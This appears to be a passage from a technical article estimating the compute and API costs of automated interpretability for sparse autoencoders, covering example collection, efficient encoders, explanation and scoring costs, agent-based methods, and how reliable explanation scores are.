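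The N² estimate depends heavily on this 1/N rule, which can be roughly checked against Paulo and colleagues' counts. If latents followed Zipf's law, with the nth most common latent active once in n tokens, then in 10 million tokens every latent in a 131,000-latent dictionary would be active at least 76 times on average, and 62% would be active fewer than 200 times. The measured share below 200 was only 30%, or 15% on the Pile, so most latents are easier to find than the rule implies. But 15% of latents were never active, whereas the rule predicts almost none. Real frequencies seem to be more spread out than Zipf's law predicts, with a small group of latents that are extremely hard to find. A project that skipped that group could spend much less than the table suggests.

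If Zipf's law did hold, half of the latents would be at most twice as common as the rarest, so halving the text would leave half of the dictionary short of examples. Researchers could also drop latents from the encoder once they had 40 examples, but the calculated saving is only half the cost. This also wouldn't work directly for autoencoders that keep the k strongest latents on each token, because the activity of each latent depends on all the others.

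Choosing which text to search could save much more. If a concept is 100 times as common in a specialised collection as in random text, 400 million tokens from that collection will contain about as many examples as 40 billion random tokens. But to choose the collection, researchers must already know roughly what the latent responds to, which is what they are searching to find out.

The team that trains a dictionary can gather examples more easily, by saving them near the end of training, when the latents have mostly settled. This would take little extra compute, because training already runs the encoder over a great deal of text. Under the 1/N rule, forty examples of each latent in OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary would take about 640 million tokens, less than 2% of the 40 billion in its training run. A dictionary with a billion latents would need 40 billion tokens, about 7% of the 590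 billion estimated earlier for training.

To do this, it would have to keep track of where each activation came from, since developers shuffle activations before training on them. Shuffling is itself a large job. While working on *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic had 100 billion activations to shuffle, about 100 TB. It used a method in which every job read the entire dataset, and shuffling eventually took days. The method that replaced it makes several passes over the data, each dividing it into pieces a hundred times smaller, until every piece fits in memory.

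Outside researchers who download a finished dictionary can't use its training run in this way, so they have to collect the examples themselves. Preparing a large release can take weeks. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* in December 2025, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents and their explanations, expected to finish uploading data and generating labels for the dictionaries by 26 January 2026.

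### Encoders that skip part of the work

The N² growth applies to encoders that compute every latent separately. Some newer designs avoid this by building many latents from a smaller set of parts or by using only part of the dictionary on each token.

Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe KronSAE, an encoder that builds each latent from two values. It divides the dictionary into h groups. In each group, it computes a first set of m values and a second set of n, then pairs each value in the first set with each in the second to make mn latents. A latent can be active only if both of its values are positive, and its strength is the square root of their product. The encoder computes h(m + n) values from the activations to produce hmn latents. With m = n = 4, it computes half as many values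 as a standard encoder.

In tests by Kurochkin and colleagues, KronSAE cut the encoder's compute by more than 40%, while the share of variance that the dictionary explained fell by less than 1%. Even with that saving, an encoder with a billion latents would use about 100 times as much compute as the subject model. The encoder's compute grows more slowly with dictionary size only if the groups get larger as the dictionary widens. With a fixed number of groups and m equal to n, the encoder's compute would grow with the square root of N, and the compute for collection with N^1.5. That is far beyond what they tested, since their dictionaries had at most 65,536 latents and m never exceeded 8. KronSAE's latents were also active less often than those of a standard autoencoder, so finding examples would take more text, which would offset some of the saving.

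Routing can save much more computation. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) splits the dictionary into many smaller autoencoders called experts. A small router uses each token's activations to choose the one expert that will process them. With 128 experts, the encoder does about 1/128 as much computation per token as a standard encoder of the same width.

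In the billion-latent example, this would reduce the encoder's compute to about 1.3 times that of the subject model, and searching 40 billion tokens would cost about $15,000 instead of $1.1 million. If the number of experts also grew in proportion to the dictionary, the encoder's compute per token would stay roughly constant, and the compute needed for collection would grow with N instead of N².

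At equal width, Mudide and colleagues' routed dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately than standard ones that keep the k strongest latents, though mostly better than older designs. One likely reason is that a concept can appear on tokens sent to different experts, so several experts may each learn a latent for it. Between 5% and 10% of the latents had a near copy elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with none in the standard version. Each copy is active only on the tokens sent to its expert, so it is rarer than a single shared latent would be and harder to find examples for. Explaining the same concept more than once would also add to the pipeline's cost.

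Most of these experiments used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and equal-width dictionaries of 24,576 latents, so the billion-latent figures are a long extrapolation. The gap in quality did shrink as dictionaries grew, which is encouraging. But researchers have to choose a routed or factorised encoder before they train the dictionary, and the existing *Gemma Scope* dictionaries, for example, have standard encoders.

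## What does it cost to explain and score one latent?

Once a project has activation examples, it pays for a language model to read them, write an explanation and test it. Published costs range from less than a tenth of a cent to about 20 cents per latent, and some recent agents use enough tokens to cost several dollars. Token prices account for part of the range, but the amount of work per latent varies far more. A project may write one explanation or 50, and test each on five passages or hundreds.

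Providers charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one, often four or five times as much, for output tokens, which it writes:

**cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price**

An explainer reads dozens of passages and writes a sentence, so input accounts for most of the cost with older models. Newer models that reason before they answer write much more, so output can cost more than input.

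### EleutherAI's $1,300

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated the cost of explaining and scoring 1.5 million latents from dictionaries for GPT-2. It came to $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against about $200,000 for earlier methods. The estimate rests on these token counts for a single latent, with prices as of 30 July 2024:

| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | GPT-4o mini, per million latents | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per million latents |
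|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explanation | 963 | 30 | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing, five examples | 778 | 12 | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation, five examples | 24,075 | 1,598 | $4,700 | $96,000 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per explanation, a million explanations cost 963 × $3 + 30 × $15, or about $3,340.

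The $8,500 covers very little testing. At the table's prices, generating 1.5 million explanations and testing each once on five examples costs about $8,900, slightly more than the $8,500. The same workload on Llama 3.1 takes 2.7 billion tokens, so $1,300 implies a price of about $0.49 per million tokens, which is plausible for the time.

In its experiments, EleutherAI tested each explanation on 70 passages with detection and another 70 with fuzzing. That takes 28 requests of five passages each, instead of one request. The calculated cost of doing this for all 1.5 million latents would have been about $17,000 with Llama 3.1 or $112,000 with Claude, 13 times the published figures.

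Part of the fall from $200,000 with earlier methods to $1,300 comes from switching to a cheaper model. If Claude were used for both explaining and scoring, an explanation and a five-example simulation for each of 1.5 million latents would cost about $149,000 in total. With the same model, replacing simulation with detection or fuzzing would alone reduce that cost by a factor of about 17.

### One hundred test examples

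Paulo and colleagues give the cost of a more realistic test, with 100 examples per latent. Each request repeats the same instructions and worked examples. Providers often discount such repeated tokens, but these prices don't include any discount.

| Test | Input tokens | Of which repeated | Output tokens | Llama 70B, per 100,000 latents | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
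| Detection | 17,000 | 11,900 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 14,200 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 87,500 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 451,000 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

All four Llama figures work out to about $0.34 per million tokens. Running both detection and fuzzing costs about 1.3 cents per latent on Llama and 11.7 cents on Claude. When Paulo and colleagues compared different settings, they used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per latent, which would double these per-latent costs.

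About 70% of the input for detection and fuzzing is repeated material, because every request includes the instructions but only five passages. Each passage is about 51 tokens long. EleutherAI's 2024 count left only 53 tokens for all five passages in a request, so either its passages were very short or its count was too low.

Embedding scores are far cheaper. A small embedding model turns the explanation and each passage into a list of numbers, and the score measures how well the passages' similarity to the explanation separates activating passages from the rest. Scoring one latent on 100 passages takes about 4,000 input tokens, so at $0.13 per million tokens, scoring 100,000 latents costs about $50. Embedding scores agree with human ratings much less than fuzzing scores do, so Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores for quick iteration or for picking out bad explanations.

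### Why simulation takes so many tokens

Simulation needs a prediction for every token rather than one per passage. In the all-at-once version, which OpenAI devised for its GPT-2 study, the prompt lists the passage one token per line, with a tab and a placeholder for the activation after each token. The scorer processes the whole list at once, and the researchers calculate each predicted activation from the probabilities the scorer gives to the numbers 0 to 10 at that token's placeholder.

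Each token of the passage therefore takes up several prompt tokens. Paulo and colleagues count 174 tokens per passage in the part of the prompt that isn't repeated, compared with 51 for detection. For a 32-token passage, 174 tokens is more than five prompt tokens per token of text. The worked examples use the same layout and add 875 repeated tokens per passage.

Without those probabilities, the scorer has to write out its predictions, which takes about 467 output tokens per passage. The repeated part of the prompt also grows to about 4,500 tokens per passage. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, output accounts for about $70,000 of the $219,100.

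### Does a million explanations really cost $200?

Paulo and colleagues also state that explaining a million latents with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $200, excluding scoring. This looks too low for the prompt they describe, which includes forty passages of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens per latent. At the $0.34 per million tokens implied by their scoring table, the passages alone would cost $435 per million latents. The instructions, worked examples, markers around the active tokens and list of activation strengths would add to that cost.

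At $0.34, $200 pays for only about 590 tokens per latent. EleutherAI measured almost the same number per explanation in 2024, with 566 non-repeated input tokens and 30 output tokens. The $200 figure may therefore be based on an older, shorter prompt with the repeated part left out, but this is a guess.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) provides a check because it used the same pipeline. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to explain and score 540 latents of a small Llama model, and also showed the explainer 40 examples with 32 tokens of context each. The work cost about $50, with $5 for explaining and $45 for scoring. At GPT-4.1's price of $2 per million input tokens, $5 would pay for up to 4,600 tokens per latent, though text in some of the study's 15 languages probably takes more tokens than English. At Llama's price of $0.34 per million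 tokens, prompts of that length would cost about $1,600 per million latents.

A million explanations can cost $200 with a shorter prompt or a cheaper model. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a structured format for explanations, puts the cost of several methods at about $170 to $210 per million latents on GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens, less than half the Llama price. On GPT-4o, the structured format would cost about $3,400 per million latents.

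Explanations written by Llama 70B with Paulo and colleagues' prompt more likely cost $500 to $1,600 per million. A billion would then cost $0.5 million to $1.6 million instead of $200,000, similar to the $1.1 million estimated earlier for collecting the examples.

Scoring still costs much more than explaining. Detection and fuzzing on 100 examples each come to about $12,600 per million latents, or 8 to 25 times the cost of writing the explanations. The GPT-4.1 study actually spent nine times as much on scoring as on explaining, which is within this range.

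### Fifty explanations per neuron

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce spent most of their money on writing explanations. Their October 2024 project covered all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B at about 4.6 cents each, or $21,125 in total.

The researchers explained each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, since the two often occur on different kinds of text. For each polarity, the explainer wrote 25 candidate explanations, each from a different random selection of 10 to 20 strongly activating passages to make the candidates more varied. The scorer then used each candidate to simulate the neuron's activations on 25 other passages, 20 strongly activating and five random. The researchers kept the candidate whose simulated activations correlated best with the real ones.

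Candidate explanations for the same neuron can score very differently. Choi and colleagues show five for one neuron in the last layer. Two about technical terms or documentation scored 0.04 and 0.01, one about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and one about capital letters scored 0.28. The best, which says that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. A project that wrote only one explanation for this neuron would probably have got a useless one.

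The explainer wrote 22.9 million candidates in all for $15,951, or about 0.07 cents each. It read about 2,200 tokens and wrote about 26 per candidate, for totals of 50.8 billion and 595 million. The total cost matches, to the cent, a price of $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. These rates are exactly double the usual ones for GPT-4o mini, presumably because the project used a fine-tuned version.

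Scoring took 2,891 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours and cost $5,174, or about 0.023 cents per candidate. By our calculation, simulating one passage cost about a fortieth of the figure in Paulo and colleagues' table for all-at-once simulation with Llama 70B.

This saving came from a scorer that Choi and colleagues made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. It takes an explanation and a passage and directly predicts the activation at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The scorer is much smaller than Llama 70B, and its prompt needs no placeholders, instructions or worked examples.

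The scorer should learn from accurate explanations, which the project lacked. Choi and colleagues therefore trained a first version on randomly chosen candidate explanations for about 2,100 neurons. They used it to pick the best candidates for another 2,000 neurons, then trained the final version on those.

### What the extra candidates buy

Writing 25 candidates instead of one multiplies the cost by 25. With one candidate for each polarity, the same project would have cost about $845.

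Choi and colleagues found that the average score of the best candidate explanation follows a power law in the number of candidates, rising quickly at first and then slowing as it approaches a ceiling. A curve fitted to results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the results for 26 to 50, so a project can estimate how much more candidates would improve the score before generating them.

Revising an explanation in response to its score has a similar limit. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron's behaviour into separate concepts and revises an explanation for each one. Revision raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, but most of the improvement came within five rounds. The system found about five concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, so five rounds would mean scoring roughly 25 explanations per neuron, half as many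 as in Choi and colleagues' project. Liu, Miao and colleagues give no price but acknowledge that the overhead may make exhaustive use impractical.

Choi and colleagues improved each candidate explanation through distillation, training a model to produce directly what had previously taken many attempts. They had GPT-4o mini write 50 candidates for each polarity of 2,000 neurons and kept the best one for each. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to write those best explanations from the activating passages, and used the resulting model as the explainer for the full project.

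The original GPT-4o mini would need about 150 candidates to match the score that the distilled version reaches with 50. The fine-tuned model cost twice as much per token, so the saving in money is smaller than the saving in candidates. Including scoring, distillation cuts the total cost by a little under half for the same quality. Generating and scoring the training candidates would have cost only about $115 at these rates, which a project of this size would recover almost immediately.

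A second round of distillation, into Llama 3.1 8B, improved the scores slightly more. Anyone can run the resulting model on their own chips without paying a provider for each token. Choi and colleagues still used GPT-4o mini for the full set because the provider's limits let them work faster than their own chips would have.

### The cost of a human expert

Choi and colleagues compared their explanations of 100 randomly chosen neurons with those of a human expert, a co-author. The expert saw the same passages as the explainer, could check the score of each attempt, and wrote about three versions per neuron. The expert took six hours, or 3.6 minutes per neuron.

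On passages that neither the automated system nor the expert had used, the automated explanations scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The automated explanation scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. This comparison might favour the automated explanations, because the scorer was trained on machine-written ones. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated it with an ordinary Llama 70B as the scorer, and the automated explanations still scored higher, at 0.38 to the expert's 0.34.

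Explaining one polarity of every neuron at the expert's pace would take about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. Each explanation would cost $1.80 at an assumed $30 an hour, compared with 2.3 cents for an automated one. The model is also one of the smaller ones in common use.

### Why the three figures differ

The three main accounts put the cost at between 0.09 and 4.6 cents per neuron or latent, a factor of about 50. The table shows what each price covers. The split between writing and testing explanations is calculated from the published token counts and prices, except that the writing cost for Paulo and colleagues is their own figure of $200 per million latents.

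| | EleutherAI, Llama 3.1 | Paulo and colleagues, Llama 70B | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations written | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Test passages per explanation | 5 | 200 | 25 |
| Test | Detection or fuzzing | Detection and fuzzing, 100 each | Simulation |
| Cost of writing | 0.05 cents | 0.02 cents | 3.5 cents |
| Cost of testing | 0.04 cents | 1.26 cents | 1.1 cents |
| Total | 0.09 cents | 1.3 cents | 4.6 cents |

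Most of the difference comes from the workloads, since all three projects paid similar token prices, between $0.30 and $0.49 per million input tokens. If each project wrote one explanation and tested it on 100 passages, the first two would cost between 0.6 and 0.8 cents with detection. Choi and colleagues' system, which has the highest published price, would be the cheapest at about 0.16 cents with simulation, because its fine-tuned scorer makes each test inexpensive.

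However, the scores from the three projects aren't interchangeable, because Choi and colleagues tested mainly on strongly activating passages, while the other two projects sampled the whole range of activation strengths. Latents have only one polarity, so Choi and colleagues' method would need 25 candidates for each instead of 50 and would cost about 2.3 cents per latent.

### Scorers that reason before they answer

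In these accounts, the scorer outputs only about 12 tokens for five passages in the detection and fuzzing tests. Some newer tests let the scorer reason before answering, which can cost much more.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) measured the cost of scoring latents from a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. In each request, the scorer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given four stretches of protein on which a latent was active and one from elsewhere, and had to pick the odd one out. Each latent took about 40 requests. Scoring 141 latents cost $28.76, or about 20 cents each, at the half-price rate for jobs that can wait and excluding the cost of writing explanations.

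The scorer's reasoning accounts for most of the cost. The scorer wrote about 460 tokens per request, and output made up 29% of the tokens but about two-thirds of the bill. Cutting the reasoning would have made the scores unreliable. When Jedryszek and Crook limited the scorer to 16 output tokens, it got 17% of the trials right on 20 latents with known meanings, slightly worse than chance. With a limit of 512, it got 97% right.

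They also underestimated the output, which was 2.2 times what they had projected from an earlier run on latents that were easy to interpret. Claude answered quickly when a pattern was obvious but reasoned at length about unclear latents, which made up most of the sample. A pilot run on a few clear examples will therefore tend to underestimate the cost of a whole dictionary.

The bill matches a standard price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Repeating Paulo and colleagues' detection test on Sonnet 4.6 with equally short answers would therefore still cost $5,500 per 100,000 latents, though the scorer would be much more capable.

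### Agents that run experiments

Agents also test their own explanations. An agent writes new text that should activate the latent, runs it through the subject model, and revises its explanation based on the result.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) compares its agent, InterpAgent, with a single explanation from the same model, GPT-4o mini. Over four rounds of revision, the agent made 13 calls and used about 17,000 tokens per latent, against 727 tokens for the single explanation. The cost per latent rose from $0.0002 to $0.0061, and the time from 7 seconds to almost 3 minutes. Working on one at a time, the agent would take 5.6 years to explain a million latents.

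The paper also projects the cost per latent on other models, up to 12.4 cents on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These projections seem too low. The one for GPT-4o mini is about 0.2 cents, less than a third of the measured cost, because it is based on fewer tokens than the agent used. If the other projections are off by the same factor, GPT-5.4 would cost about 41 cents per latent at the prices the paper lists.

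It isn't clear from the win rates alone that this money buys better explanations on average. A revised explanation ranked first for 79% of latents with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. Each original competed against up to four revisions, so if there were four and all five explanations were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Gemini and Claude are close to that rate, and GPT-4o mini is well below it. Some revisions were clear improvements. In one case, the agent discovered that a latent supposedly about technology and troubleshooting responded to informal French.

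Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tested more expensive agents. Their system, DAFI, explains what activates a latent, what the latent makes the subject model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. The input score in the table below measures whether the explanation correctly predicts which new texts activate the latent. Some of these texts are near misses that should leave it inactive. The output score measures how well the explanation matches the words that become more likely when the researchers amplify the latent. All the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. The paper reports token counts but no prices, so the cost column assumes $0.34 per million tokens, the price in Paulo and colleagues' table.

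| Method | Tokens per latent | Assumed cost | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Change, a simple method for outputs only | 4,840 | $0.002 | – | 28% |
| DAFI | 758,000 | $0.26 | 91% | 67% |
| SAGE, an earlier agent for inputs only | 796,000 | $0.27 | 78% | – |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent, no token limit | 13.3 million | $4.52 | 94% | 55% |

DAFI uses about 45 times as many tokens as InterpAgent. Agents resend much of their earlier work with every call, so a discount for repeated tokens could reduce the cost considerably. Using a more expensive model could raise the cost tenfold. These figures exclude the cost of running the subject model.

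The evidence that the extra work helps is stronger here. Of 250 latents, 8% met all of the paper's quality thresholds after DAFI's first attempt, and 80% did after revision. DAFI revises its explanations to raise the same scores that the paper reports, so those scores probably overstate how good the explanations are. But two human researchers who rated 40 of the latents without seeing the scores agreed with at least 92% of DAFI's pass-or-fail decisions on how inputs and outputs connect.

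The work needed per latent varies widely. DAFI finished 145 of the 250 latents within two rounds, but eight took all ten. Claude Code used a median of 8.7 million tokens per latent, but one latent took 53 million. DAFI reduced its workload by keeping notes on revisions that had worked. After 120 latents, its average number of rounds on a separate test set had fallen from 4.0 to 2.4, and its pass rate had risen from 58% to 92%.

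Limiting an agent's token budget can increase the number of tokens it uses for each latent it explains successfully. Liu, Li and colleagues also ran Claude Code under a rule that it couldn't start another round once it had used as many tokens as DAFI. It still used 3.1 million tokens per latent, because a single round often exceeded the limit. Only 2 of 25 latents met all the thresholds, which is about 39 million tokens per success. Without the limit, 19 of the 25 passed, at about 17 million tokens per success.

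## How much testing does an explanation need?

Testing an explanation usually costs more than writing it, so testing is the obvious place to save money. How much a project can cut depends on the purpose of the scores. A handful of passages per latent is enough to estimate the average quality of a large dictionary. Deciding whether to trust a single explanation takes far more, and some problems remain no matter how many ordinary passages the scorer reads.

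### Five passages or a hundred

Suppose an explanation lets the scorer classify 80% of passages correctly. If a project measures this on n independent passages, the standard error of the score is

**√(0.8 × 0.2 / n)**

If an explanation is right on 80% of passages overall, its test score has a standard error of about 18 percentage points with five passages and 4 with 100. With five passages, it gets a perfect score about a third of the time and 60% or less about a quarter of the time. An explanation no better than a coin toss gets all five right 3% of the time, so about 31,000 out of a million such explanations would get perfect scores. With 100 passages, practically none of them would reach even 80%.

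These errors mostly cancel in an average. When 1,000 latents are tested on five passages each, the errors contribute a standard error of only about 0.6 points to the mean score. EleutherAI's 2024 budget of five passages per latent would therefore have been enough to grade a dictionary as a whole, but not to identify its bad explanations.

Choosing between two explanations of the same latent is even harder. If their true accuracies are 80% and 85%, testing each on a separate set of 100 passages measures the 5-point gap with a standard error of 5.4 points. Each test would need about 460 passages to make the gap twice its standard error. Testing both explanations on the same passages reduces this number, because a confusing passage then tends to lower both scores.

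The choice of activating passages also matters. Paulo and colleagues drew ten passages from each tenth of a latent's activation range. One latent was active on "buffer" and, more weakly, on words such as "buff" and "Buffy". An explanation written from the strongest examples covered only buffers and scored 0.74 on detection, while one written from the whole range also covered the other words and scored 0.93. A test that used only the strongest passages would have hidden this difference. Sampling the whole range costs nothing extra if the project kept weaker examples when it collected activations.

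### Rare latents and false alarms

A balanced test has equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, but in ordinary text each latent activates in less than 0.01% of contexts, according to Paulo and colleagues.

If a latent is active in exactly 0.01% of passages, and a scorer using its explanation flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the explanation's accuracy on a balanced test is 97%. In a million ordinary passages, the latent is active in 100. The scorer flags 95 of those, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 passages where the latent is inactive. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are correct.

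In general, the share of flags that are right is

**πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)**

where π is the share of passages that activate the latent, s is the share of those that the scorer catches, and f is the share of the other passages that it wrongly flags. Activation collection already gives an estimate of π, so a project can calculate this figure without further model calls if it knows s and f well enough.

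The 0.01% case is extreme for a dictionary of moderate size. If 50 of 131,000 latents are active on each token, the average latent is active in at most 1.2% of 32-token passages, and at that rate about half of the flags would be right. The widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million live latents, with fewer than 300 active per token. Its average latent is therefore active in at most 0.08% of passages, and at most 7% of the flags would be right. Wider dictionaries therefore need more precise explanations, and their rarest latents need much more precise ones than the average latent does.

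If a latent is active on only 1% of the passages that match its explanation, the explanation describes something about 100 times as common as what the latent responds to. It may still help a researcher who sees the latent active on a passage and wants a rough idea why. But it is a poor basis for predicting when the latent will be active or for searching a dictionary for a specific concept.

Testing on more random passages would eventually expose the problem, but it would be expensive. If f is 1%, a test with 50 non-activating passages has a 61% chance of containing no false flags. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.01%, the scorer would have to judge about 30,000 such passages without an error. At the Llama 70B price in Paulo and colleagues' cost table, detection on that many passages would cost about $1.76 per latent.

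### Harder negative examples

Random passages are also too easy a test. Paulo and colleagues point out that most of them don't contain the word a latent responds to, so they can't show whether it responds to that word in general or only in a certain context. For the latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word stop" would do well on random text but fail on passages about bus stops.

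One way to find good counterexamples is to look for latents whose directions in the dictionary are close to that of the latent being tested, then choose passages that activate one of these neighbours but not the latent itself. Paulo and colleagues propose this method, citing earlier work in which a significant fraction of explanations couldn't distinguish a latent from its close neighbours. Lamsiyah and colleagues require tests of this kind for their strongest grade of evidence. They also describe a check for "descriptive collision", in which one explanation also fits unrelated latents.

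A small embedding model can also find passages that resemble the explanation. Embedding a million passages of 40 tokens would cost about $5 at the price Paulo and colleagues give, and the same passages could be used for every latent.

A hard passage costs no more to score than an easy one, so 100 hard negatives add about 0.6 cents per latent with detection. To find the neighbours, comparing every pair of directions in a dictionary of 34 million latents would take about 10 chip-hours and cost $32 at the H100 speed and price assumed earlier. For a billion latents it would cost about $27,000, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents.

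Researchers must also confirm that the latent is inactive on the chosen passages. They can look this up if they stored the activations sparsely. If they kept only a running list of the strongest examples, they would have to run the encoder again, because a passage with a weak activation could also be missing from the list.

Results on hard negatives show which confusions an explanation permits, but the share of these passages wrongly flagged is not an estimate of f, because such passages are much rarer in ordinary text than in the test.

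### Do the scores repeat?

Scores also depend on pipeline choices unrelated to the latent. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, using one layer each of Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. The main dictionaries had 16,384 and 65,536 latents.

Each experiment was meant to score about 250 latents. The explainer was usually given ten strongly activating passages, and a small Google model, Gemini Flash, scored the explanation by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the explained concept, and the score is high if the passages that express it also activate the latent most strongly.

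The researchers then varied one part of the pipeline at a time:

- The corpus was the Pile, web text from C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- The draw was one of five random selections of ten passages from each latent's top 100.
- The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- The wording was the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

For comparison, they also scored dictionaries with three different architectures. The table divides the variance in scores among these five sources, in per cent.

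| Subject model | Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia-160M | Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia-160M | Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M | Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus-8B | Simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus-8B | Detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
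| Apertus-8B | Fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus-8B | Purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The four pipeline choices together have a larger effect than architecture in every row. If two papers report different average scores for their dictionaries, the difference may therefore come only from the corpus or sampling. Some of the corpus effect could be real, since a latent for legal language should behave differently on source code. That explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4. Both are general text, yet the latents with the best simulation scores on one were no more likely than chance to be the best on the other.

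Van der Ben and colleagues also calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. They treat 0.75 as good and anything below 0.5 as poor. Across draws, reliability ranged from about −0.08 to 0.35, which is poor for all four scores. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.85 when they changed the explainer, and from 0.24 to 0.93 when they changed only the wording.

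The rankings were just as unstable. Of the ten latents ranked most interpretable in each draw, two draws shared only about one or none under simulation, detection and purity, and two or three under fuzzing. These counts are calculated from the published overlaps.

For one Pythia latent, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation score still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score stayed at 0.65. Differences between the explanations therefore didn't cause the spread in simulation scores, and comparing the texts of explanations can't reveal an unstable score.

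Some of the variation between draws seems to come from the experiment's design. On Pythia, the average simulation score over about 240 latents was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another. Independent random draws for that many latents should give averages within a few hundredths of each other. The five draws also came in the same order by average score on both subject models. One possible cause is that each draw picked the same positions from every latent's top 100. A shared shift like this would exaggerate the draw's part of the variance but wouldn't by itself change the rankings.

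A simpler likely cause of the reshuffling is the small size of the tests. Detection used ten activating and ten non-activating passages per latent, so one changed answer moved the score by 0.05. The standard deviation of scores across latents in the draw experiment was also about 0.05. The results are strong evidence against ranking latents with 20 passages, but weaker evidence against ranking them with 200. Van der Ben and colleagues limit their conclusions to the configurations they tested, which used one scorer and one layer per model.

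One recommendation is to run a stability check before interpreting any score. A project repeats the pipeline with several random draws, then calculates the reliability of the scores and how much the top-ranked latents overlap between draws. The check needs only a sample of latents, so its cost doesn't grow with the dictionary.

### Agreement with human ratings

Van der Ben and colleagues call fuzzing unreliable under every variation they tried, but Paulo and colleagues found that it agreed with people better than any other score. Their raters judged how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 passages, on a scale from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

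Reliability and agreement with people are different properties, but low reliability limits agreement. As a rough rule, a score's correlation with another measure can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the explainer or the wording, fuzzing's reliability was between 0.13 and 0.30, which would cap the correlation at about 0.55. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between fuzzing scores and human ratings. That requires a reliability of at least 0.48, so their fuzzing scores must have been more stable.

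The two set-ups differ enough to explain this. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per latent, drawn from the whole activation range, and a prompt with worked examples. Their median fuzzing score was about 0.76, and the middle half of the latents scored between 0.67 and 0.86. Van der Ben and colleagues used far fewer passages, and their published prompt has no worked examples. Their average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When nearly every latent scores about the same, small random differences determine the ranking.

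So fuzzing can track human judgement in a test that works well but be almost useless in a weaker one. Even in the weaker set-up, it was the most reliable of the four scores across draws, with reliabilities of 0.35 and 0.16. Its sensitivity to paraphrase might mean that the scorer reacts to wording, as van der Ben and colleagues conclude, or that near-chance scores are mostly noise. Scoring the same explanation twice would help distinguish these possibilities, but they didn't do this in any of their variations.

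The human evidence is also limited. With 81 explanations, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.79, so fuzzing's lead over detection and simulation may be due to chance. And the raters judged how well an explanation fitted the passages they were shown, which gives little information about false alarms on other passages.

Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes, which is a better reason to use both. One explanation in Paulo et al. describes verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised the right kind of word when it was marked, but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear in almost any passage.

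### Random models and random dictionaries

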